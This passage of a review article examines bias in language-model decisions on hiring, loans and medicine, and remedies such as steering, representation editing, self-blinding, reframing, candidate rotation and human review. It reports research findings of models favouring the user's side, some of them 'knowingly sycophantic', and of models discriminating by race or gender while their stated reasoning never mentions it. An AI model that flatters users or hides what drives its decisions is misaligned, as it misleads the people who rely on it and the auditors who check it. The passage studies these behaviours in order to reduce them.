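| Social | 1.7 | 0.1 | −0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
| Response | 1.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −1.1 |

Llama kept its abilities at a steering strength of 0.1, but its bias score fell by only 5% to 9%. The 25 tests don't show how strengths of 1.6 to 3.0 affected its abilities. Qwen's losses were severe when it was steered strongly. Its score on a test of medical knowledge fell by 50.5 points when it was steered against judgment biases, which would rule it out for advising on patients.

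A preliminary check suggests that strong steering can damage a model even more. The researchers asked the model ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France and the number of days in a week. Accuracy fell from 100% to 6.7% at a steering strength of 0.5, and to zero at strengths of 1.0 and above. They later replaced this check because it was too crude, but the result raises the possibility that bias fell partly because the model was too damaged to respond to the anchor.

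The researchers' own controls provide the most damaging evidence. They repeated the steering at a strength of 1.5 with 100 random directions instead of the learned ones. They could not distinguish the effect of the learned direction from that of the random ones in any of the eight combinations of model and bias family. On average, the learned directions lowered the bias score by 0.120 and the random directions by 0.113. Directions at right angles to the learned ones and directions learned from a different bias family worked about as well.

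The random directions reduced the scores more than the learned directions did in three of the eight combinations. This contradicts Huang and colleagues' claim that the learned directions have a "systematic and unidirectional" advantage, which is their reason for thinking these directions capture something real. They also accept that any sufficiently large disturbance reduces the scores, so CogBias provides little evidence that v represents a bias or that steering removes one. Its recommendation to reserve steering for judgment and information-processing biases is also hard to accept, since Qwen lost 11 to 19 points for these families.

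### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

The best evidence for changing the model concerns social bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) asked models whether to interview job applicants. They used real résumés from information technology and changed only details such as the name, to make the same applicant appear Black or White, or male or female. Every prompt included one of four warnings against discrimination, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement about fair hiring.

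The warnings worked in simple prompts, where the differences in interview rates were close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details about Meta, the gap between Black and White applicants in Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 percentage points. Gaps of 6 to 9 points appeared in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The largest gaps, averaged over the four warnings, reached 12 points.

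All the gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. They remained about the same size after Karvonen and Marks removed the phrases about diversity from Meta's description of its culture, which suggests that those phrases were not the main cause.

The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before deciding, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. This last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, since Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. Because such small changes to the prompt could remove or restore the bias, an employer that had tested its warning on one version could not have relied on it to work with another.

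Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the bias. Karvonen and Marks searched them for mentions of race or gender and found none. They also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet, this time running as a reasoning model, changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. Neither race nor gender appeared in its reasoning.

Their remedy was to edit the model's internal numbers on race and gender. They first found a direction for each attribute by comparing the average numbers for two groups, as in CogBias, but used a separate set of invented scenarios instead of the résumés. They also scaled each number by how much it normally varies. If u is the resulting direction, with a length of 1, then h · u measures how far a token's numbers lie along it. The edit is:

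h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

Here b is the midpoint between the two groups' averages along u. The two-number example shows how this edit differs from steering. Suppose (6, 5) and (3, 1) are the averages for White and Black applicants, and both numbers normally vary by the same amount. The direction u is again (0.6, 0.8). The groups' averages lie at 7.6 and 2.6 along u, so b is 5.1. An applicant whose numbers are (7, 4) lies at 7.4, and the edit moves that applicant down by 2.3 along u. An applicant at (2, 3) lies at 3.6 and moves up by 1.5. Both end at 5.1, so their positions along u no longer distinguish them. The edit changes nothing at right angles to u.

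Karvonen and Marks applied the edit to every token in every layer of four open models: Mistral Small 24B, Gemma 2 27B and two sizes of Gemma 3. The edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every realistic test, and usually below 1 point. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, the models' scores fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. In settings that had shown no bias, the share of applicants accepted changed by at most 1.8 points, so the edit did not work merely by disrupting the models' decisions.

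Another experiment suggests that the edit affects how the models represent race. The researchers replaced the names with membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Howard, or at a mostly White university, such as Georgetown. Some models favoured the graduates of Black colleges. The edit greatly reduced this gap, even though its directions came from scenarios that stated race or signalled it through names. The college was a proxy, meaning permitted information that reveals a protected characteristic. An employer could not have removed it without deleting a legitimate qualification.

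These tests leave out much of a real hiring process. They covered two racial groups and two genders, and the prompts generally had no detailed job description. They measured whether the models treated the groups alike, but not whether the models chose the best applicants. In medicine, the same edit could do harm, because a patient's sex can be relevant to the diagnosis.

The results do not show that editing would work for cognitive bias. A hiring decision doesn't need the applicant's race, so removing that information from the model does little harm. But an anchor in a loan file is a number, and the model needs numbers to assess the applicant's income and debts. An edit against anchoring would have to remove the irrelevant figure's influence without changing how the model uses the others, which is much harder than making a single attribute neutral.

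### Tracing an anchor through the network

Targeting the effect of one irrelevant number would require knowing how that number influences the model's answer. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* investigates this in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, before and after their later training. The researchers turned 100 questions with numerical answers into multiple-choice questions with nine options each. The anchored prompts included a sentence about a slot machine that mentioned a high or low number, and the control prompts replaced that number with a string of Xs.

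They measured how strongly the model preferred the correct option over the option that matched the anchor. They then ran the control prompt but replaced most of the network's internal numbers with those from the anchored prompt, leaving only a selected part unchanged. If that part carries the anchor's influence, leaving it unchanged should restore the original preference. Suppose the preference is 2 with the control prompt and −1 with the anchored one. If leaving a few connections unchanged gives a preference of 1.7, that recovers 2.7 of the 3 points lost, or 90%.

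Connections between the network's components accounted for anchoring much better than the components themselves. On a scale where 1 means that even a small selection recovers the whole difference, methods that selected connections scored 0.84 to 0.97, and methods that selected components scored 0.36 to 0.71. Anchoring in these models therefore seems to depend on how information moves through the network, so looking for a few "biased" components to switch off would probably miss much of it.

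High and low anchors affected the models through largely the same connections, so a single fix might work for both. But the important connections were in earlier layers in Llama than in Qwen, and later training changed which ones mattered most. Engineers might have to search for the important connections again in every model and after each update.

The experiment explains anchoring but doesn't provide a remedy, because it restored the original preference by copying numbers from a run without the anchor. A bank that had a version of the file without the anchor could just use the model's answer to that version. A practical method would have to recognise and block the anchor's influence without a clean copy.

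### Training the model to correct itself

Training could in principle produce a lasting change without anyone having to locate the bias. *Debias It Yourself* tests this with its five procedures against stereotypes. In individuation, for example, the model focuses on the person instead of the group, gathers details about that person and adjusts its first judgment. The researchers gave the model the procedures as examples in the prompt, as training data, or as instructions for revising an earlier answer.

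They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5 27B on 500 examples of the procedures and 100 general ones. Training alone reduced bias only modestly and inconsistently. Most of the reduction came from revision. In a comparison with 11 earlier methods, revision alone and revision combined with training took the top two places on all three models. Revision alone ranked higher of the two on the two larger models.

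Training Llama 3.1 8B only on gender stereotypes also reduced its bias on other dimensions, by up to 14.8%. The trained models kept their accuracy on reasoning tests. But the researchers acknowledge they cannot tell whether training changed how the models process social information or only taught them to give answers that score well.

The results favor prompts over training, because revision requires only an extra instruction. Xu and colleagues' comparison of the two approaches also favored prompts. Itzhak and colleagues' experiment suggests one reason. If pretraining largely determines a model's biases, a few hundred examples after pretraining may not be enough to change them. These experiments did not test using far more data or changing the pretraining itself.

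### Who can change a model

Organisations that rent a commercial model cannot use any of these methods, because they have no access to its neural network. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out steering models such as GPT-4 and Claude. Karvonen and Marks found bias in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash but could test their remedy only on open models.

An organisation could run an open model on its own computers and edit the model's race and gender directions, or use Wang and colleagues' method to make the order of applicants irrelevant. It would need engineers who can modify the network, and it would have to find new directions for each model, since those from Llama and Qwen in CogBias had almost nothing in common. It might also have to accept a less capable model. For a large employer that screens thousands of applicants, the fairness gains could outweigh these drawbacks,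 but a small admissions office is unlikely to have the staff.

Developers of commercial models could make these changes and offer them to every customer. That would be more efficient than each customer writing its own warnings, but customers would have to trust the developer's account of what had changed inside the model. They could still check its behaviour with paired tests. Karvonen and Marks's results suggest running these tests with the employer's full prompt, including the company description and the selection rule, because the same models looked fair without them.

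## Changing the procedure: withheld information, repeated comparisons and human review

Even an organisation that rents its model decides what the model reads, how many times to present a case to it and what staff do with the answer. Advocates of changing the procedure therefore recommend withholding facts the model doesn't need, instead of asking it to ignore them. When there are several equally good ways to present a case, they also advise against relying on the answer to just one of them.

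An advantage of both rules is that they don't depend on how the model responds to an instruction. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, warnings against discrimination worked in simple prompts but failed in realistic ones. A model that never receives an applicant's race, directly or through a proxy, can't respond to it in either kind of prompt. The office also doesn't need to know where the bias comes from, and it can keep the same procedure when it changes models. But it has to pay for extra model calls and staff time, and it may withhold information that matters to the decision.

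### Asking a model to forget

People are bad at working out what they would have thought without a piece of information, even when paid to try. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) tested whether two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1, do better.

Their 65 scenarios each end in a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, and "yes" always favours that person. The researchers wrote each scenario for two genders and four races, which gave 520 prompts. They also wrote a blinded version of each scenario that leaves out race and gender and uses "they" as the pronoun. The model's answer to the blinded version is the standard for comparison, because it shows what the model decides when race and gender are actually withheld.

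The researchers measured each answer as the log-odds of "yes", ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of "yes". Including race and gender moved Qwen's answers by an average of 1.34 and GPT-4.1's by 3.85. A shift of 1.34 would raise a 50% chance of "yes" to 79%, and a shift of 3.85 would raise it to 98%. If the model was already nearly certain, the same shifts might not change any decisions.

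The table gives the average distance from the blinded answer under different instructions.

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only from a redacted version in the same conversation | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The instruction to answer as if the model didn't know the information described the task most exactly, but it moved them furthest. Even a version of the text with that information removed didn't help while the original was still in the conversation.

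The instructions often changed the models' general willingness to say "yes", so these distances don't show that discrimination increased. The first three instructions mostly reduced the differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people under all of them. With the redacted text in the conversation, no significant differences by race or gender remained. For a scholarship committee, the change in willingness is a separate problem because it affects how many people get the money.

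An instruction could also reverse a bias in individual scenarios. GPT-4.1 favoured men for one scholarship by 0.67, but favoured women by 1.95 when told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender.

### Calling a fresh copy

Christian and Mazor then gave each model a tool that sends a prompt to a new copy of the same model and returns the reply. The tool allows self-blinding, in which the model reads the full case, rewrites it without the biasing facts, sends that version to the copy, and reads the copy's decision before giving its own.

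The models seldom used the tool unprompted. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it in 30% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 24%. Those rates were only 1% and 0% when the models were told not to discriminate, which is closer to what an employer would write. The redactions were also imperfect. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to its copy, but under the instruction to ignore them it left in gendered pronouns a third of the time, and Qwen did so in 78% of its requests. Some requests also left out the question.

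The researchers therefore supplied correct redactions themselves and measured what the models did with the copy's answer. If q is the probability that the copy says "yes", the probability of a final "yes" is:

P(yes) = q × y₁ + (1 − q) × y₀

Here y₁ is the probability that the informed model says "yes" after the copy says "yes", and y₀ is the probability that it says "yes" after the copy says "no". Suppose the copy approves a loan with probability 0.70, and the informed model says "yes" 95% of the time after a "yes" and 10% of the time after a "no". The final probability of approval is 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.695, close to the blinded result of 0.70.

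Both models mostly deferred to the copy. Their final answers were closer to the blinded answers than they had been with no instruction, and neither model significantly favoured any race or gender. The redaction in this test was perfect, so an office that left the redacting to the model should expect a smaller benefit. But the office could redact every file as a fixed first step and use the copy's answer as the recommendation, so that the model that saw the full file would have no part in the decision.

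### When the informed model overrides its copy

The case for leaving it out is stronger in Christian and Mazor's other experiment, which tested sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They wrote 60 disputes over matters such as dirty dishes, inheritance and child custody, and every prompt included both parties' full accounts. Only the order of the accounts and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed, and they averaged the results over the two orders.

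Describing a position as the user's own raised Qwen's support for it by 16.10 on the log-odds scale and GPT-4.1's by 9.34. Qwen favoured the user in all 60 disputes, and its bias stayed above 11 even with instructions. Telling GPT-4.1 not to be sycophantic made it side against the user by 5.94. The other two instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias but did not remove it.

For the blinded copy, the researchers replaced the labels with random letters, such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side". The informed models again mostly deferred to the copy, but more often when it had sided with the user. Qwen accepted 94% of the answers that favoured the user and 89% of the others, while GPT-4.1 accepted 83% and 76%. Qwen's published overall rate, 85%, is lower than both of its separate rates, so these figures can't all describe the same cases. If GPT-4.1's copy sided with users in half of all disputes,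 GPT-4.1's final answer would favour the user in 53.5% of them, a small bias that remains even though the model was given an unbiased answer.

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", but the results have another possible explanation. The informed model's prompt still contains "my side", and that label may affect how the model weighs the copy's answer, just as it affected the original decision. Either way, an office that wants the blinded decision should use it directly.

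If the office does let the informed model make the final decision, it still gets a useful record. Karvonen and Marks found that models' written explanations never mentioned the race or gender that had changed their decisions. With self-blinding, an auditor can read exactly what the copy received and count how often the informed model overrode it, and in whose favour.

### What redaction leaves in and what it takes out

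Removing race and gender was easy in these scenarios because the text stated them outright. A real résumé may reveal them through a name, a college or a post such as treasurer of an Asian student union. Deleting the post would also delete evidence that the applicant has managed money. Changing it to "treasurer of a student organisation" keeps the qualification and removes most of the information about race. Other proxies, such as a neighbourhood in a loan file or a historically Black college, are harder to replace with a more general description.

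An office can check its redaction by asking a separate model to guess each applicant's gender from redacted past files. If the guesses are right 80% of the time in a pool that is half women, the files still contain proxies for gender. Guesses no better than chance would suggest that the redaction worked, though another model might find proxies the first one missed.

The opposite mistake is to remove a fact needed for the decision, such as a patient's sex when abdominal pain could be a sign of an ectopic pregnancy. Hiding a fact can also be unfair. A two-year gap in a résumé looks worse to a reader who doesn't know that the applicant was on parental leave. Christian and Mazor acknowledge that knowing a fact sometimes makes a decision fairer. They left age out of their tests because they couldn't separate legitimate uses of it, such as legal age limits for army recruits, from illegitimate ones.

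When it is unclear whether information is relevant, the office could reveal it in stages. A hospital might ask one copy of a model for a diagnosis without the referring doctor's opinion, save the answer, and then give another copy the full file. If the answers agree, the opinion made no visible difference. If they disagree, a doctor can check whether the referral contained new evidence, such as an examination finding, or only a conclusion. The hospital pays for two model calls per case but needs a doctor to review only the disagreements.

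Blinding suits anchors, earlier verdicts and other people's opinions, since these can be left out of the file. The wording of a question and the order of a list of applicants can't be left out, so the alternative for framing effects and order bias is to vary the wording or order and compare the answers.

### Putting the opposite question

Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, studied how the framing of a question changes a model's social bias. In one example, Barbara and Richard stay behind after a party. Asked who was "acting calm and reasonably", Qwen2.5-3B chose Richard. Asked who was "acting irrationally", it answered that this was undetermined. The text supported neither person, so "undetermined" was the correct answer to both questions, and a test that used only the second would have found no bias.

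The researchers define framing disparity as the bias score under positive wording minus the score under negative wording. In BBQ, the stereotype question set this example comes from, scores run from −100 to 100, where zero means no lean towards or against the stereotype. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.9 on positively worded questions about disability and 13.1 on negatively worded ones, a disparity of −12.3.

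Their remedy, also called DeFrame, takes four calls per question:

1. The model answers the original question.
2. It rewrites the question with the opposite wording, for example by changing "irrationally" to "calmly".
3. It reads both questions and writes a guideline for answering them consistently and without bias.
4. It checks its first answer against the guideline and keeps or revises it.

Self-help also rewrites the question, but it aims for a neutral version and then answers only that. DeFrame keeps both wordings in view.

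On BBQ, DeFrame reduced the average bias score of eight small models (3 to 14 billion parameters) by 93% and the framing disparity by 92%. Llama's framing disparity in the disability category fell from 12.3 points to 0.2 in absolute value.

However, the test was unusually favourable to the method. Lim and colleagues used only the BBQ questions that lack the information needed to choose a person, so a model that always answered "unknown" would have had a perfect score. In their prompt for the guideline, they also tell the model to require an answer such as "unknown" whenever the evidence is insufficient. Including the BBQ questions whose text identifies the right person would have shown whether DeFrame makes models too reluctant to choose.

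It is also unclear how much the opposite question helps. When the researchers added the steps to Llama 3.1 8B one at a time, self-revision and the guideline cut its bias score on disability from 7.0 to 0.5 without the opposite question. Adding that question then reduced the framing disparity on disability from 3.4 to 0.2, but hardly changed it on gender (2.8 to 2.5) or race (0.8 before and after).

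Results on yes-or-no decisions, which are more relevant to an admissions or loan office, are weaker. The researchers compared, in log-odds, how favourably each model treated women and men when asked, for example, whether to approve a claim or to reject it. The framing disparity shrank in five of the eight models and grew in three. Its average size fell from 0.168 to 0.075, but one model, Qwen2.5 7B, accounts for most of that drop. Without it, the average fell only from 0.080 to 0.070.

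These decisions come from the same collection that Christian and Mazor adapted and found to have serious faults. In 91% of the groups of prompts that should have differed only by race, other words differed too. One group called a 60-year-old army recruit "elderly" when she was white and "young" when she was Black. Lim and colleagues kept the original descriptions, so some of the bias they measured between demographic groups may come from the wording. The wording should affect the comparison between framings less, because both versions of a question use the same description.

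An office could skip the guideline and ask the model both questions in separate conversations. With a framing effect as large as GPT-4's in the BiasBuster tests, at least 405 of every 1,000 applicants would get contradictory recommendations. That would expose the problem, but someone would still have to decide those cases. Some biases would also appear under both wordings, so comparing the answers wouldn't reveal them. *BiasLab* (2026) put workplace questions to models in opposite framings and found a uniform preference for using AI in hiring, so an employer would be unwise to treat their advice on that question as neutral.

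### Rotating the candidates

Order bias is easier to average out because the office can put every applicant in every position. Suppose a professor asks a model to score four applicants for one place. Based on their files alone, the model would give Amina 70, Bruno 72, Chen 75 and Dalia 68, but it adds 8 points for whoever is listed first and 4 for whoever is listed second. The professor runs the comparison four times, each in a separate conversation, and moves the first applicant to the end of the list after each run.

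| Order of the list | Amina | Bruno | Chen | Dalia | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amina, Bruno, Chen, Dalia | 78 | 76 | 75 | 68 | Amina |
| Bruno, Chen, Dalia, Amina | 70 | 80 | 79 | 68 | Bruno |
| Chen, Dalia, Amina, Bruno | 70 | 72 | 83 | 72 | Chen |
| Dalia, Amina, Bruno, Chen | 74 | 72 | 75 | 76 | Dalia |
| Average | 73 | 75 | 78 | 71 | Chen |

The applicant listed first wins every run. If the professor had asked only for a name, the four runs would have ended in a four-way tie, which would reveal the order bias but not help the professor choose. Averaging the scores restores the right ranking, because each applicant received the same 12 extra points over the four runs. It also halves the typical random error, if the errors are independent. Asking for several estimates in one answer is a different method, because the earlier estimates can influence the later ones.

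Simple rotation doesn't vary the neighbours much. Bruno comes straight after Amina in three of the four lists, so if an applicant looks worse after a strong one, he suffers for it repeatedly. The professor can avoid this with the same number of runs by using these orders:

- Amina, Bruno, Dalia, Chen
- Bruno, Chen, Amina, Dalia
- Chen, Dalia, Bruno, Amina
- Dalia, Amina, Chen, Bruno

Each applicant still takes each position once, and now also comes directly after each of the others once.

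Averaging scores across different orders cannot correct an error that is the same in every order. Suppose Bruno's file should score 80, but the model gives it 72 because it underrates his university. All four of his scores are 8 points too low, and so is his average. He should have beaten Chen 83 to 78, but he loses 75 to 78. Because the error appears in all four runs, a professor who took this consistency as confirmation would be more confident in the wrong choice.

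Rotation also takes much more computation with long lists. Putting each of 40 applicants in every position once takes 40 calls with 40 files in each, so the model processes 1,600 files. Scoring each file in its own conversation takes 40 calls with one file each and removes the order. The model then can't compare applicants directly, so the office has to rely on it to apply the same standard in every conversation.

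### Do reviewers correct biased advice?

The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants only if the reviewers notice and correct biased recommendations.

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this with 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, two of them white men and two of them men from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). The fifth was unqualified and was included partly to disguise the purpose of the study. The résumés signalled race through names and student or cultural organisations.

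Participants first chose without advice, then saw recommendations in three more rounds. These came from a simulated AI so that the researchers could control its bias. It was neutral in one round, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third. The moderate level came from tests of three real language models. With three places and four qualified candidates, participants had to favour one group two to one. The table shows how often they favoured white candidates for well-paid jobs such as construction manager or nurse practitioner.

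| Recommendations | AI favoured white candidates | Participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Neutral | 50.0% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias towards white candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias towards white candidates | 100.0% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26.3% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0.0% | 9.3% |

Participants reproduced moderate bias in the recommendations almost exactly and corrected only about a tenth of severe bias. Even among participants who called the recommendations poor, the preference for white candidates in well-paid jobs fell by about 45 points when the recommendations were severely biased towards the other group.

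A reviewer with four minutes and four equally good candidates may reasonably use the AI's recommendation as a tie-breaker. The experiment shows that many small, defensible decisions like this can add up to discrimination, but not that people would follow a biased AI in preferring a worse candidate to a better one. A reviewer who sees one shortlist with two white men on it can't tell that the system favours white men in three shortlists out of four. To detect that, somebody has to look at the totals or run paired tests on the system.

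Before they chose, some participants took an implicit association test, a timed sorting task meant to detect unconscious associations. According to the university's account, this reduced bias by 13%. In the paper, this figure describes a trend, and none of the direct comparisons behind it was statistically significant. This result is weak evidence for adding such tests to hiring training.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

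Reviewers might do better if they had to think about the case before reading the recommendation. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three ways of making people do this. One group gave an answer first and could change it after seeing the AI's suggestion. Another waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and a third had to click a button to see it. Other participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, or had no AI.

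The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the questions. The table gives the share of questions in which participants identified it.

| Questions | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Three forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

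When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% under the forcing designs. The explanations did not prevent this overreliance. The forcing designs recovered some of the lost accuracy, but participants without AI still did far better on these questions.

Overall accuracy was about the same with and without forcing, so people must also have rejected some good advice. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the figures imply that accuracy on the rest fell from about 72% to 67%. A hospital might accept that trade-off if following bad advice does more harm than ignoring good advice.

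The three designs didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment supports making people think more than it supports specifically having them decide before they see the advice. However, Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier work in which people made better decisions when they saw the advice only after deciding for themselves. In their own experiment, when the AI was wrong, only participants who enjoy demanding mental work became significantly better at the whole task, including the choice of replacement.

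Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and tended to trust and like a system less when it helped them resist wrong suggestions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much friction can increase mental load and reduce performance. A loan officer who must reach a view on every file before seeing the model's advice also saves little time, which removes much of the reason for using a model. The bank could instead require officers to decide first on a random sample of files. Comparing those decisions with the ones officers make after seeing the advice would show how much the advice changes their decisions.

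Wilson and colleagues didn't have participants commit to a shortlist before seeing the recommendation, so it's unclear how well deciding first would work in hiring. It's encouraging that their participants chose evenly without advice, but some recruiters won't, and an unaided decision is a good safeguard only if it's less biased than the model's.

### What European law asks of reviewers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply the system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limitations. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. The requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and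 particularly to systems that make recommendations for people to act on.

Making reviewers aware of automation bias is a modest goal, because a provider could train every reviewer about the bias without reducing it. In the hiring experiment, the recommendations swayed even the participants who thought poorly of them.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily address human oversight requirements. For a more direct check, an employer could copy the hiring experiment by inserting recommendations with a known bias into a training exercise and measuring how many its reviewers correct.

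The rule doesn't yet apply to most of the uses discussed here. The business federation FEDIL lists employment screening, credit scoring and education among the high-risk uses whose deadline has moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The EU made this change in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation published in July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into regulated products. The deadlines were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October only one had appeared, on quality management, so providers still have no harmonised standard for human oversight.

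## Whether newer models, longer reasoning or repeated estimates remove the bias

Many of the failures described so far come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, which newer models have replaced. If the newer models no longer make the same mistakes, an office could upgrade instead of paying for redaction, rotation and extra reviews. Some evidence supports this hope. Kraishan cites research in which the intuitive errors of early GPT models had weakened or vanished by the time of ChatGPT. Jhang cites a comparison based on the rule that two things together can't be more likely than either one alone. GPT-5 broke the rule in 18.8% of its judgments, and people broke it in 58.5% of theirs.

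The hope that longer reasoning will reduce bias comes from psychology. Dual-process theories divide human thinking into fast, associative thinking that produces first impressions and slow, deliberate thinking that can overrule them. They attribute anchoring and framing effects to fast thinking. If a model's written reasoning works like deliberation, its biases should shrink as it reasons for longer. A related idea is to ask the model for several estimates and average them, because some experiments found that the average of one person's repeated guesses was more accurate than a single guess.

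### Anchoring in larger models and reasoning models

The best evidence for the hopeful view concerns anchoring. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025, a different team from CogBias) tested 11 models on 100 questions. In 60 of them, the model had to compare the answer with an anchor before estimating it, for example by first saying whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords. The other 40 opened with an unrelated number, such as the result of a slot machine. The researchers asked each model most questions 100 times per condition.

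The table gives results for seven of the models. The anchoring index covers the 60 comparison questions and uses plain differences instead of logarithms. People usually score between 0.4 and 0.6. The last column gives the share of all questions with a clear anchoring effect.

| Model | Anchoring index | Questions with clear anchoring |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.618 | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.463 | 40.0% |
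| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.394 | 34.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.475 | 37.0% |
| GPT-4o | 0.340 | 27.3% |
| Qwen3 235B (reasoning) | 0.321 | 22.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 0.278 | 25.0% |

Larger models generally showed less anchoring, although GPT-4o mini showed more than the small Llama 3.1 8B. The advantage of the reasoning models is less certain. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, showed clear anchoring on 19 of the 60 comparison questions, compared with 22 for GPT-4o. The two models also come from different companies and differ in much more than reasoning.

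Larger models may also resist these anchors because they know more facts. Huang and colleagues tried to choose questions the models couldn't already answer, but in Jhang's tests, most of the questions that were too familiar to newer models came from the same set.

Asking ordinary models to think harder had mixed results. Telling them to think "carefully and cautiously" slightly lowered the index of Llama 3.1 8B and slightly raised that of Qwen2.5 7B. A more elaborate method, in which the model first sets a standard for its answer, cut the share of comparison questions on which Llama showed clear anchoring from 38.3% to 19.0%. But on the questions with unrelated numbers, the share rose from 29.0% to 33.3% for Llama and from 35.0% to 50.0% for Qwen.

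*How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied anchoring in simulated price negotiations between a seller model and a buyer model. In one example, the seller's target price for an apartment was $2,550 and the buyer's was $1,530. When GPT-4o played both sides without special instructions, they agreed on $2,150. When the researchers told the seller to open above its target, it asked for $2,750 and the agreed price rose to $2,450.

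The researchers scored each deal from the buyer's side. A score of 1 means the buyer paid its target price, and 0 means the price was 70% of the way from that target to the seller's. In the apartment example, the high opening price lowered the buyer's score from 0.13 to −0.29. The table gives the average drop over 322 negotiations, both for buyers that didn't know about the seller's tactic and for buyers that had been told.

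| Buyer | Drop without a warning | Drop with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 (reasoning) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Takenami and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring. QwQ's results support this, and Qwen2.5 is a fairly close comparison because QwQ was built from it. But OpenAI's o1 lost as much as GPT-4o until it received a warning. Reasoning seems to have helped o1 use the warning, but not detect the tactic without it.

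A negotiation is also an imperfect test of anchoring. A seller that opens higher has more room to make concessions, so a buyer that bargains weakly may pay more even if it judges the apartment's value correctly.

### Stronger models that followed the anchor

Lou and Sun (2024) reached a much less hopeful conclusion in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*. They took 62 questions from a forecasting game about everyday events such as share prices, flight times and the weather. One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa on Sunday afternoon and mentioned that it had been 68°F a week earlier. The two anchored versions added another player's prediction, either 60°F or 76°F. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered each version 30 times.

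In the results that match this example, GPT-4o's average forecasts were 15.3 degrees apart, almost the full 16 degrees between the two predictions. The gap was 15.6 degrees with an instruction to ignore the prediction and 15.9 with an instruction to reason step by step. Another player's guess is some evidence about the weather, but hardly enough to justify adopting it almost unchanged.

Lou and Sun conclude that stronger models are more consistently biased. Excluding eight questions whose first hint was irrelevant, they made 162 comparisons between high and low anchors. The answers didn't move in the direction of the anchors in 11 comparisons, nine of which came from GPT-3.5. But a consistent effect isn't necessarily a large one. GPT-3.5's answers varied more from run to run, which could hide an anchor's effect. Factual hints, such as last week's highest share price, often moved its answers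 further than they moved GPT-4's. GPT-4's average anchoring index was 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who had answered the same questions.

The type of question may explain part of the disagreement with Huang and colleagues. Owusu and Feldman found that a model is easier to anchor when its confidence in its answer is low, a finding that *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* also cites. A large model can have high confidence in a fact about Norway but has much less basis for confidence in a forecast of next Sunday's weather, and a loan recommendation is closer to the forecast.

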